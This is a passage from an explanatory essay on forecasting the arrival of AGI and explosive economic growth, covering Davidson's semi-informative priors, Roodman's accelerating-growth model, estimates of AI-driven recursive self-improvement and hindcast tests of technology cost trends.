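- The number of virtual successes, *v*, determines how fast she moves away from *f* as failures accumulate.
- The start date is when she begins counting failures.
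- The definition of a trial might be a year, or some amount of research or computation.

The first two inputs describe an imaginary record like Laplace's. He assumed one success and one failure. With *f* = 1/300 and *v* = 1, the forecaster assumes one success and 299 failures. With *v* = 10 she assumes ten successes and 2,990 failures, which gives the same first-trial probability but makes the real failures count for much less. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

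1/(1/f + n/v)

Davidson chose *v*, the number of virtual successes, by asking how far a run of failures should reasonably lower the estimate. Suppose *f*, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/100, and a hundred years of work then fail. If *v* is 0.1, the annual chance drops to 1/1,100, which seems too large a drop for a result that was not very surprising. If *v* is 10, it drops only to 1/110, which seems too small a drop. If *v* is 1, it drops to 1/200. He settled on values between 0.5 and 1.

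With *v* = 1 the yearly chances of failure cancel as they did before, and the probability of success within *m* more trials, after *n* failures, is

P = 1 − (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n + m − 1)

For AGI, counting from 1956, *n* is 70 and *m* is 74. With *f* = 1/300 the fraction is 369/443, so the probability of arrival by the end of 2100 is about 17 percent. Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's 51 percent again. The table shows how this probability changes with *f*.

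| First-trial probability | Time to even odds, as seen from 1956 | Probability in 2027 | Probability by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 1.4% | 51% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 0.8% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 0.6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 0.3% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 0.09% | 6% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 years | 0.03% | 2% |

The lower the first-trial probability, the less the failures matter. With *f* = 1/300, a forecaster who had seen no failures would put the chance of success within 74 years at 20 percent, and 70 failures lower that only to 17 percent. Seventy years is a short time for a project that was expected to take about three hundred, so decades without success do not show that AGI must be far away, though people sometimes argue that they do. A forecaster who uses this method and gives AGI less than 5 percent by 2100 needs a first-trial probability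 below about 1/1,340, which implies that in 1956 it was reasonable to expect more than 1,300 years of work before the odds of success were even.

The 70 failures in a row are strong evidence against Laplace's starting point of *f* = 1/2. They had a 1 in 71 chance of happening if *f* was 1/2, and an 81 percent chance if it was 1/300. Someone who thought these two values equally likely in 1956 should now be about 98 percent confident in the lower one.

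The other inputs matter less if their values are reasonable. With *f* = 1/300, using half a virtual success lowers the probability from 17 percent to about 14 percent. With an unlimited number of virtual successes, the forecaster would learn nothing from failures, so the hazard rate would stay at 1/300 and the probability would be 22 percent. A start date of 2000, around when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives 19 percent, while a start date of 1650, around when philosophers began trying to express rational thought in symbols, gives 10 percent.

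A critic could say that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then as a full trial gives a 1 percent probability by 2100. Davidson replies that a year in the Bronze Age produced far less technical progress than a year today, so it should count as a fraction of a trial. He weighted the years in three ways, by world population, by economic growth and by growth in French income per person. The nearly seven thousand years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 trials, which would bring the forecast for 2100 to between 11 and 13 percent.

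### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort because more researchers get more done in a year, and AI research has grown unusually fast. Davidson therefore ran the calculation twice more, once defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and once as a 1 percent increase in the computation used for the largest AI system so far.

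He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI needs. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success and the field grew exponentially, almost all of the probability would fall within one period of about twenty years, and he saw no basis for that much precision.

The number of researchers in American research and development grew by about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson set the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at that typical rate would get the same forecast as before. He estimated, mainly from counts of published papers, that AI research grew by about 11 percent a year. At that pace, each calendar year counts as about 2.5 years of growth at the typical rate. This adds both past failures and future chances of success, and raises his estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

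Over a century, the difference depends on how long the growth lasts. Extending his method to 2100 gives 28 percent if the field keeps growing at 11 percent a year, but the field would then be more than 2,000 times its present size. If growth falls to the typical 4.3 percent after 2036, the result is about 19 percent, close to the 17 percent from counting calendar years. A boom in research therefore matters much more for a forecast of the next ten years than for one that runs to 2100.

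Davidson needed to convert growth in computation into an equivalent amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. His forecast for 2036 was then 7 percent if the largest system cost $100 million to train by that year, and 13 percent if it cost $100 billion.

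His central figure for computation is 15 percent, higher than either because he also averaged in some comparisons with biology. One comparison assumes a 50 percent chance of AGI by the time a system has used as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years. Another uses the far larger amount performed by the nervous systems of all animals during evolution. Davidson says he doesn't literally believe these hypotheses and that they depart from the spirit of a method meant to avoid detailed claims about AI, so the computation figure deserves the least trust of the three.

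For his overall estimate, Davidson initially weighted each kind of trial at 30 percent and the possibility that AGI is impossible at 10 percent, then adjusted these weights because no one had built AGI by the end of 2020. The 2060 figures come from Karnofsky's summary of the report, and the rest come from Davidson.

| Estimate | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036, counting years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
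| By 2036, counting research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| By 2036, counting computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| By 2036, combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| By 2060, combined | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| By 2100, combined | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The combined central estimates imply a hazard rate of about 0.5 percent a year up to 2036 and about 0.2 percent a year afterwards. The rate falls mainly because he assumed that research and spending on computation would grow more slowly. The estimates date from the end of 2020, and three or four of their 20 percentage points covered the six years since then. Removing those points leaves a probability of about 17 percent for the rest of the century.

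### Choosing the first-trial probability

Almost everything depends on *f*, which no formula supplies. Davidson took it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
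| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he listed 11 major scientific and technical achievements, which took a median of 75 years. That median alone would put *f* near 1/76 and the probability of AGI by 2100 at 34 percent. But the list leaves out fields that failed, so his cautious estimate gives a field like AI only a 25 percent chance of reaching its goal within a century, which yields the figure of 1/300.

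The third class, transformative developments of every kind, provides a ceiling, because AGI cannot be more likely in a given year than all such developments combined. The estimate assumes that there have been two so far, and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technical progress. The figure for mathematics comes from AI Impacts, which found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. The mathematics data are the best of the four classes, but proving a theorem is not much like building a machine that can do everything people do.

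The second class tests whether the method gives sensible answers when applied widely. Davidson counted ten transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If each had the same 17 percent chance by 2100 as AGI has in the worked example, we would expect 1.7 of them this century, nearly as many as in all of history. Perhaps research is now fast enough to make this realistic. Otherwise, most of the ten need a much lower first-trial probability than AGI, and there should be a reason for treating AGI as an exception. Davidson gives three: AGI is a central aim of a large and well-funded field, most experts think it is feasible in principle, and the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible.

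Davidson calls all of his arguments for *f* fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. Academics who reviewed his report suggested other reference classes, including the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation. Their examples were the computer, which took about a century from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and flight, which took well over 2,000 years from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. If the computer's wait was typical, *f* is about 1/100 and AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2100. Using the wait for flight instead would give about 3 percent. Both examples belong to the same reference class, and either can reasonably be compared to AGI.

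The method therefore can't settle a disagreement between someone who compares the technology to the computer and someone who compares it to flight, but they can use it to see what they disagree about and how much it matters. A forecaster can make her estimate depend a little less on her choice of class by listing several classes before she works out what any of them implies, and by reporting the range of results. For the values of *f* that Davidson favours, 1/1,000 to 1/100, the results range from 6 to 30 percent.

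Hindsight can also distort the choice of *f*. A forecaster who picks *f* today knows that AGI did not arrive in 1970 or 1990. If that knowledge makes her choose a low *f*, and she then updates on 70 years of failure, she counts the failures twice and her forecast is too low.

No one knows whether forecasts made this way are well calibrated. Davidson proposed testing this by applying the method to technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and comparing the probabilities with what happened, but he had not carried out the test.

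Even a careful reader can mistake one of these probabilities for another. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (Epoch AI, 2022), a visual guide to the method, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 percent. His figure was 1/300, or about 0.3 percent, and 4 percent was his probability of AGI by 2036 when each year counts as a trial. Using 4 percent as the first-trial probability would raise the probability of AGI by 2100 from 17 percent to 44 percent.

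### Whether research is a series of trials

Nobody could have made a working light bulb in 1500, however many times they tried. The chance was zero until people had electric current, good vacuum pumps and suitable materials, and then rose quickly. AI researchers in 1957 were presumably in a similar position. Invention does not fit a model in which every year has the same chance of success and the forecast is highest for the first year.

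Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it makes little difference by now. He built other versions in which AGI requires several achievements, so that the annual chance starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. To compare them fairly, he gave every version a 25 percent chance of AGI in the first hundred years. The probability by 2036 was 4.2 percent with one achievement, 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. The probability rises because the hundred-year total is fixed, so a lower chance in the early years means a higher chance later. In a version where the achievements had to come in order, the annual chance after about 50 years was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

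These versions agree so well because the forecaster is assumed to know only that at least one achievement is missing. If she knows that more than one is missing, the forecast can fall steeply. When Laplace's rule is applied separately to each missing achievement, with 70 years of failure behind each, the probability of reaching them all by 2100 is 51 percent for one achievement, 26 percent for two and 13 percent for three. This calculation treats the achievements as independent, but in practice a single advance often helps with several problems, so the true drop is probably smaller. Even so, Davidson's defence works only for a forecaster who has no idea how much is left to do, and anyone who studies the technology closely will have some idea.

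The definition of a trial matters less than it first appears to if the forecaster chooses *f* and the trial together. Suppose she switches from years to months but still thinks, as of 1956, that the technology has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 299 years. Her first-trial probability becomes 1/3,589, she counts 840 failures and 888 future trials, and the answer is still 17 percent. In the early years, Laplace's rule gives different answers for months and years because it assigns the first trial a 50 percent chance however short the trial is. Switching from years to computation is different because it changes the forecaster's view of what drives progress. Davidson chose the weights on his three definitions by intuition.

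### What the method leaves out

Davidson describes his forecaster as someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year she hears how many people work on AI, how much computation they use and whether they have built AGI, but she never learns what any AI system can do. Anyone who used the 17 percent as a final answer for a forecast of AGI in 2026 would therefore be ignoring most of the available evidence.

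Davidson left this evidence out deliberately, because he wanted a prior that a forecaster could then update. Even in 2021 he thought his figures for the next few years were too high, since the systems of the time were clearly far from AGI. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025 cut his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8 percent to 4.6 percent. He also says the method is of little use where people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, or where the event would have obvious precursors. For example, a large settlement on Mars next year would require preparations that would be visible long before.

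When the forecaster comes out of isolation and updates on what AI systems can do, she should check what her prior already includes. If she counted computation as trials, its fast growth has already raised her forecast, and she can't raise it again for the same growth. She can still update on new abilities, to the extent that they are better or worse than she would have expected from that much computation. Counting calendar years is cruder, but she can then use the whole trend as evidence.

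The prior also determines how strong the rest of the evidence has to be. Karnofsky gives transformative AI about a two-in-three chance by 2100, and no first-trial probability in the table above produces a figure that high, not even Laplace's. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's 20 percent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 to reach Karnofsky's figure. That ratio is substantial, but it is a small fraction of the 180 she would need to raise the probability that this is the most important century from 1 in 1,000 to 15 percent.

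## What economic history says about a radical break

A technology that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did should eventually change how fast the world economy grows. A forecaster can therefore compare her prior with the growth record, which goes back much further than any research field. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks how likely the world is to see explosive growth before 2100. He defines this as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Gross world product now grows by about 3 percent a year.

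At 3 percent annual growth, output doubles about every 23 years, and at 30 percent it doubles in less than three. Ten years of 30 percent growth would multiply output by almost 14, while 3 percent growth from now through 2100 would multiply it by about 9.

Explosive growth by 2100 should be less likely than transformative technology, because it is a stricter test. The industrial revolution never took world growth anywhere near 30 percent a year, and a new technology could also change society greatly while growth stayed in single figures.

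### Two readings of the record

On one reading, a break is improbable because growth has been steady for so long. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) writes that an economist might reasonably expect population growth to slow, poorer countries to finish catching up, and world growth to settle at 2.5 percent a year or less.

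Davidson describes a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by an average of less than 5 percent a year until 2100. This is weaker evidence against explosive growth than it seems, because seventy years at 2 percent followed by five years at 30 percent would average less than 4 percent. The organisers also showed the experts growth figures only for 1900 to 2000 and did not ask them about explosive growth.

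On the other reading, growth has accelerated for thousands of years, and another jump would continue the pattern. The table uses Davidson's dates, which are based on Roodman's data.

| World growth per year | First exceeded | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 5000 BCE | 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | 1400 | 230 years |
| 3% | Shortly after 1900 | 23 years |
| 30% | Not yet | 2.6 years |

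People often object that annual growth of 30 percent is far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Davidson replies that the same was true of 0.3 percent in 1400 and of 3 percent in 1900. That is fair, but the last tenfold rise took about 500 years, and the next would have to happen in less than 75 to arrive by 2100. The intervals have been shrinking, since the previous tenfold rise took about 6,400 years. But if they had kept shrinking in the same proportion, the next rise would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30 percent in the 1940s.

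Both readings describe real data, the first on output per person in the richest countries and the second on total world output, which also reflects population growth and poorer countries catching up. Davidson gives more weight to the first for the near future because its data are recent and better. Over longer periods, Davidson gives increasing weight to the second.

### Roodman's model of accelerating growth

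Roodman turned the second reading into a mathematical model, which Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, explains in less technical terms. Without its random shocks and some smaller terms, the model is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where *Y* is world output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman's estimate of *B*, using data from 10,000 BCE onwards, is 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes only about two thirds as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take about 14, 9 and 6. However many doublings follow, they all fit within about 63 years of the start, so output becomes infinite at a finite date. Calling that date *T*, the growth rate in year *t* is

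growth rate = 1/(B × (T − t))

Roodman's median estimate of *T* is 2047, give or take 16 years. With that value, the formula predicts that growth reaches 0.3 percent in about 1440, 3 percent in the mid-1980s and 30 percent in about 2041. The first date is close to the historical record, but growth reached 3 percent some eighty years earlier than the formula predicts and then stopped accelerating. The formula gives 6.5 percent growth for 2019, nearly twice the average of the preceding two decades.

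The full model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates. Davidson reports a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80 percent chance that this year falls between 2034 and 2065. Karnofsky gives the projection as 2043 to 2065, which leaves out the years before the median.

According to the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes that the equation is correct, so nobody should adopt it as a credence. Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of his simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. The four figures since 1990 were all surprisingly low. The model therefore misses both the industrial revolution and the steady growth that followed.

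A similar equation has already failed for population. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of data and announced, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could either grow enormously or shrink. He doesn't expect output to become infinite, because new inventions take time to spread and an economy can use up resources it depends on. When he added natural resources to one simulation, output shot up and then collapsed.

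The fit to ancient history is also less impressive than it looks. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each, and his next figure is for 5000 BCE. Davidson thinks growth may not have accelerated at all between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE. If so, history may contain a few separate jumps instead of a smooth acceleration, and the forecaster would again have to estimate the probability by counting past revolutions, which gives about 2 percent per century.

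### Why growth stopped accelerating

Economists can explain why a larger economy might grow faster. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough or a machine. Roodman gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, since it amounts to building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology as well makes both copies twice as productive, so output quadruples. If every generation adds its output to each of the four inputs, each input grows from 1 to 2, then 6, then 42, and output grows from 1 to 4, then 36, then 1,764.

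The feedback loop only works if extra output leads to extra people. This probably happened in poor farming societies, where more food allowed the population to grow. But from about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, which Davidson thinks broke the loop. Growth then stayed roughly constant because the number of researchers kept rising while new ideas became harder to find.

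Davidson assigns a probability of about 75 percent to the view that population growth ultimately explains the steady economic growth of recent times. If that view is right, it is too optimistic to assume that ordinary growth will stay steady. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, so the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly, and income growth should slow too.

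Some evidence for the older loop between population and ideas comes from five regions that rising seas cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. The economist Michael Kremer found that their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population when they were separated. The chance of five regions matching at random is 1 in 120. But Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain part of the match without any effect of population on ideas.

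AI could restore the feedback loop between output and new ideas. If machines could do every job more cheaply than people, firms could use extra output to build more of them, and some of the new machines would do research. Davidson finds that adding this assumption to standard growth models, including those designed to explain the steady growth since 1900, usually produces explosive growth. He uses this extreme assumption to show what would follow from full automation, not to estimate how likely it is.

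### What could hold growth back

Davidson's models allow for ideas becoming harder to find, but they still imply explosive growth because the number of artificial researchers rises faster than the difficulty of research. The growing difficulty is therefore not a strong objection to explosive growth by itself.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Davidson illustrates them with a cheese sandwich, which requires someone to make the bread, make the cheese and put them together. If each step takes a minute and machines make the first two instantaneous, a worker can produce at most three times as many sandwiches. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would reach a threefold limit in about four years. If people still had to do only a tenth of the work, the limit would be tenfold, and the economy would reach it in about nine years. Partial automation could therefore produce explosive growth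 for a while, but sustaining it would require machines to take over almost all tasks or people to find ways of doing without the rest.

Physical and legal limits could also slow growth, since mines, experiments and planning permission all take time. Davidson puts the probability that some such limit would prevent 30 percent growth below 50 percent, though he says he has spent very little time on the question. He points out that China's economy grew by 9.5 percent a year for four decades and that bacteria can double in ten minutes. But China was copying technology that already existed elsewhere, and the bacteria example shows only that physics allows fast growth. Local political opposition has already slowed the building of data centres, leading to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

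If explosive growth were close, economists should be able to see early signs of it. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for such signs, using American data on such things as productivity, wages and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Davidson reports that five tests suggested the economy was not heading towards explosive growth, while two suggested it was, but so slowly that it would arrive around 2100. Nordhaus's data end in 2014, so they cannot reflect the recent AI boom. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but hardly changed it for the second half of the century.

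### Whether AI improves itself fast enough

Davidson's loop runs through the whole economy, but a smaller one, in which AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, could start sooner. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong this smaller loop must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without growth in the number of researchers or in computing power.

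One analysis measures AI progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Based on past models, it estimates that gaining one point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, which is how much developers get from the same computing power. It also estimates that 15 percent more efficiency takes about 15 percent more research effort, because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. If each point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, each advance provides the extra research effort needed for the next.

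Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per index point. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic said that its Claude models made them four times as productive, and the index rose by 16 points over roughly the same period. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

The comparison depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenfold annual gain. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. However, they consider the engineers' fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4 percent per point, below both thresholds. On balance, the loop is probably still too weak, but it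 is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Two of the authors, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), call these estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even such an acceleration might not produce explosive economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and these improvements may do little for the rest of the economy. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

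### Moving the prior without fixing a date

Davidson estimates a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to allow explosive growth by 2100, and a more than one in three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. Together these imply at least a 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100, and his own estimate is about 30 percent. Only the estimate for growth given AI comes from growth economics. He bases the estimate for AI's arrival on surveys and AI forecasts, including his own semi-informative priors, so a forecaster who has already used those cannot count his total as independent support.

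The growth record is most useful for ruling out a very low probability of explosive growth given AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2100, but thinks 30 percent annual growth is so strange that it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance even with AGI. Her overall probability of explosive growth is then 1 in 5,000, compared with about 7 percent if she used Davidson's one in three. To defend the lower figure, she would have to be almost certain that machines cannot replace the missing workers or that some bottleneck will prevent explosive growth, and the evidence for either is too weak to justify that certainty.

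Estimates of the date are much less stable. When Davidson made a model like Roodman's start from the actual growth rate of recent decades, it predicted explosive growth about 40 years later. Karnofsky says the lack of any acceleration today makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. To say more about the date, a forecaster has to look at how fast the technology itself is improving.

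## What a visible technical trend is evidence for

People who expect a transformative technology can usually point to a graph of something improving year after year, such as the cost of a component or the power of a machine. A forecaster should update her prior according to how much more often such trends appear for technologies that arrive than for technologies that don't.

Suppose her prior for arrival by 2100 is 20 percent. She thinks a trend like this one is visible beforehand for 70 percent of the technologies that arrive and 35 percent of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 4, and her credence rises to about 33 percent. If she had looked for such a trend and found none, the likelihood ratio would have been 30 to 65, and her credence would have fallen to about 10 percent.

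These percentages are only an illustration. To measure them, a historian would need a list of technologies people once hoped for, drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed, and a record of the trends visible at the time.

A trend is evidence that a technology will arrive if such trends appear more often before arrivals than before failures, and a steeper trend is stronger evidence only if it raises the ratio between those two rates. For example, a long, steady improvement in the factor holding a technology back might appear before 60 percent of arrivals and only 10 percent of failures. Observing it would then raise a 20 percent prior to 60 percent.

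### Which trends people remember and show

A forecaster who estimates the two percentages from famous examples will probably overrate trends, because people forget the trends that didn't produce a technology. In the example above, 20 of every 100 technologies arrive and 80 fail. A visible trend precedes 14 of the arrivals and 28 of the failures, so one third of the 42 trends lead to an arrival. If history books cover all 14 successes but only 7 of the 28 failures, a forecaster who relies on them will conclude that two thirds of trends lead to an arrival, and will use a likelihood ratio of 8 instead of the correct 2.

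The people who present a trend have often chosen what to measure, and a promoter with several measures can show the one that looks best. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight ways to measure progress in cotton gins, the machines that remove seeds from cotton, including the cotton processed per minute in a laboratory, the cotton processed per worker per day and the number of workers injured.

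Suppose there are three independent measures, each with the 70 and 35 percent chances from the example. The chance that at least one shows a good trend is 97 percent if the technology will arrive and 73 percent if it will not. The likelihood ratio drops from 2 to about 1.3, and a 20 percent prior rises only to 25 percent. Measures of the same technology usually move together, so the ratio probably drops less in practice. The forecaster can avoid most of the problem by deciding which measure matters before looking at any graphs.

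In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky compares a useful trend to water heating in a pan. Water that has gone from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit shows no bubbles, but anyone who knows that it boils at 212 can tell it is getting closer to boiling. This prediction requires knowing the boiling point as well as the trend. Karnofsky thinks experts would fiercely dispute any single scale of AI capability, so he prefers to extrapolate underlying factors such as the size and cost of AI models.

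### A test on 53 technologies

Even a well-chosen trend may not continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly forecasts based on cost trends go wrong. They started from a general form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year, so the logarithm of its cost falls in a straight line. Farmer and Lafond added random shocks:

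y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here *y_t* is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, and *μ* is the drift, the average yearly change. The shock *n_t* averages zero and has standard deviation *K*. This is a random walk with drift, so shocks accumulate. After an unusually bad year, the next year starts from the new level, and the cost does not tend to return to its old trend line.

For solar modules (the panels without wiring or installation), the drift is −0.10 and *K* is 0.15. In a typical year, the price change is therefore between a 5 percent rise and a 22 percent fall.

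Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies, which they chose mainly because data were available. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. About three quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals, plastics and metals. The others include transistors, black-and-white televisions and Japanese beer. The cost of carbon black, a pigment, fell by about 1 percent a year, while the cost of sequencing DNA fell by 57 percent a year.

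They tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a date in the past using only the data available then. For each starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, projected it forward and compared the result with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with time about as fast as the model predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version implied. Farmer and Lafond corrected this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next (autocorrelation), so that an unusually good year tends to follow another. When they chose the strength of this effect to match the errors, the model fitted well at nearly every horizon. Beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress had been slightly slower than forecast. Using up to 16 past changes instead of five also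 improved the forecasts, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable.

The test makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they would be in real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether it counted as improving. A forecaster in the early years would not have known whether her technology would end up among the 53 they kept or the 13 they left out. The results held when they removed random halves of the 53, but that check does not measure the effect of leaving out the 13. All 66 technologies already existed as products, so the data include no trend towards something nobody managed to build.

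### How errors grow with the horizon

If we ignore autocorrelation, we can derive in a few lines how the errors grow. To forecast *τ* years ahead, we add *τ* times the estimated drift to today's log cost. This forecast can go wrong in two ways.

First, there will be *τ* new shocks. Each has variance *K*², and independent variances add up, so together they contribute *τK*².

Second, the estimated drift is slightly off. It is an average of *m* yearly changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies the drift by *τ*, which multiplies the variance by *τ*², so this error contributes *τ*²*K*²/*m*. Adding the two and taking the square root gives

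standard deviation of the error = K√(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For longer forecasts, the error in the drift is the larger part. The table uses solar-like values, with a drift of −0.10, *K* = 0.15 and 20 years of data. Because the error is in logarithms, one standard deviation corresponds to multiplying or dividing the forecast cost by some factor, and the actual cost should fall within that range about two times in three.

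| Years ahead | Central forecast | One standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 times cheaper | Factor of 1.8 | 1.5 to 4.9 times cheaper |
| 20 | 7.4 times cheaper | Factor of 2.6 | 2.9 to 19 times cheaper |
| 50 | 150 times cheaper | Factor of 7 | 20 to 1,100 times cheaper |
| 74 | 1,600 times cheaper | Factor of 16 | 100 to 27,000 times cheaper |

With autocorrelation as strong as Farmer and Lafond estimated, the factor rises from 1.8 to 2.2 at 10 years and from 16 to about 45 at 74 years.

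A wide range can still be informative. Suppose a machine becomes practical once a component costs a hundredth of today's price. The central forecast is that this will take 46 years. If the model holds, the component has about an 84 percent chance of being that cheap by the end of 2100, or 77 percent with the stronger autocorrelation. If it has to be 10,000 times cheaper, the 84 percent figure drops to 26 percent. The result depends heavily on the threshold, which has to come from a source other than the cost data.

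The model has barely been tested over such long periods. Farmer and Lafond report that their results hardly changed when they included horizons of up to 73 years. But only one of their 53 series, on American milk, covers more than 40 years, so every forecast of more than 34 years was about milk. They also note that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which suggests that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less. The uncertainty for 2100 should therefore be at least as large as the last row of the table shows.

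### Progress with time or with production

Under Moore's law, progress depends on time. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, instead ties progress to production experience, with cost falling by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. The cost of solar panels falls by about 23 percent per doubling.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two laws by hindcasting on 51 of the 53 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though the test used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

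The two laws agree because production has usually grown at a steady percentage rate. Let *r* be the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production, and *ω* the change in log cost for each unit of that growth. Wright's law then gives a yearly change of

μ = ω × r

which is a constant, just as in Moore's law. For solar panels *ω* is −0.380 and *r* is 0.318, which gives −0.121. The drift measured directly from prices over the same period is also −0.121. Cumulative production is smoother than yearly production, because one good or bad year hardly changes a running total, so the data rarely contain the large swings that would show which law is right.

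The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters when production growth changes. If cumulative solar production grew by 10 percent a year instead of its historical 37 percent, panels would cost about half as much after 20 years under Wright's law, but one-eleventh as much under Moore's law. The difference is especially important at the end of an investment boom, because a forecaster who extends the boom's trend by calendar year is assuming that spending will keep growing.

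Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that production causes costs to fall. Lower prices also make people buy more, which would produce the same correlation. They cite research on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. A more basic limitation is that a technology that doesn't exist yet has no production to count. Forecasters can apply Wright's law only to components that people already make for other purposes, and those may become cheap whether or not anyone is working on the new technology.

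### Jumps ahead of the trend

Some inventions far exceed what past trends would have predicted. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for historical cases. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on social media, offering rewards and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They examined 38 trends for which they could find data.

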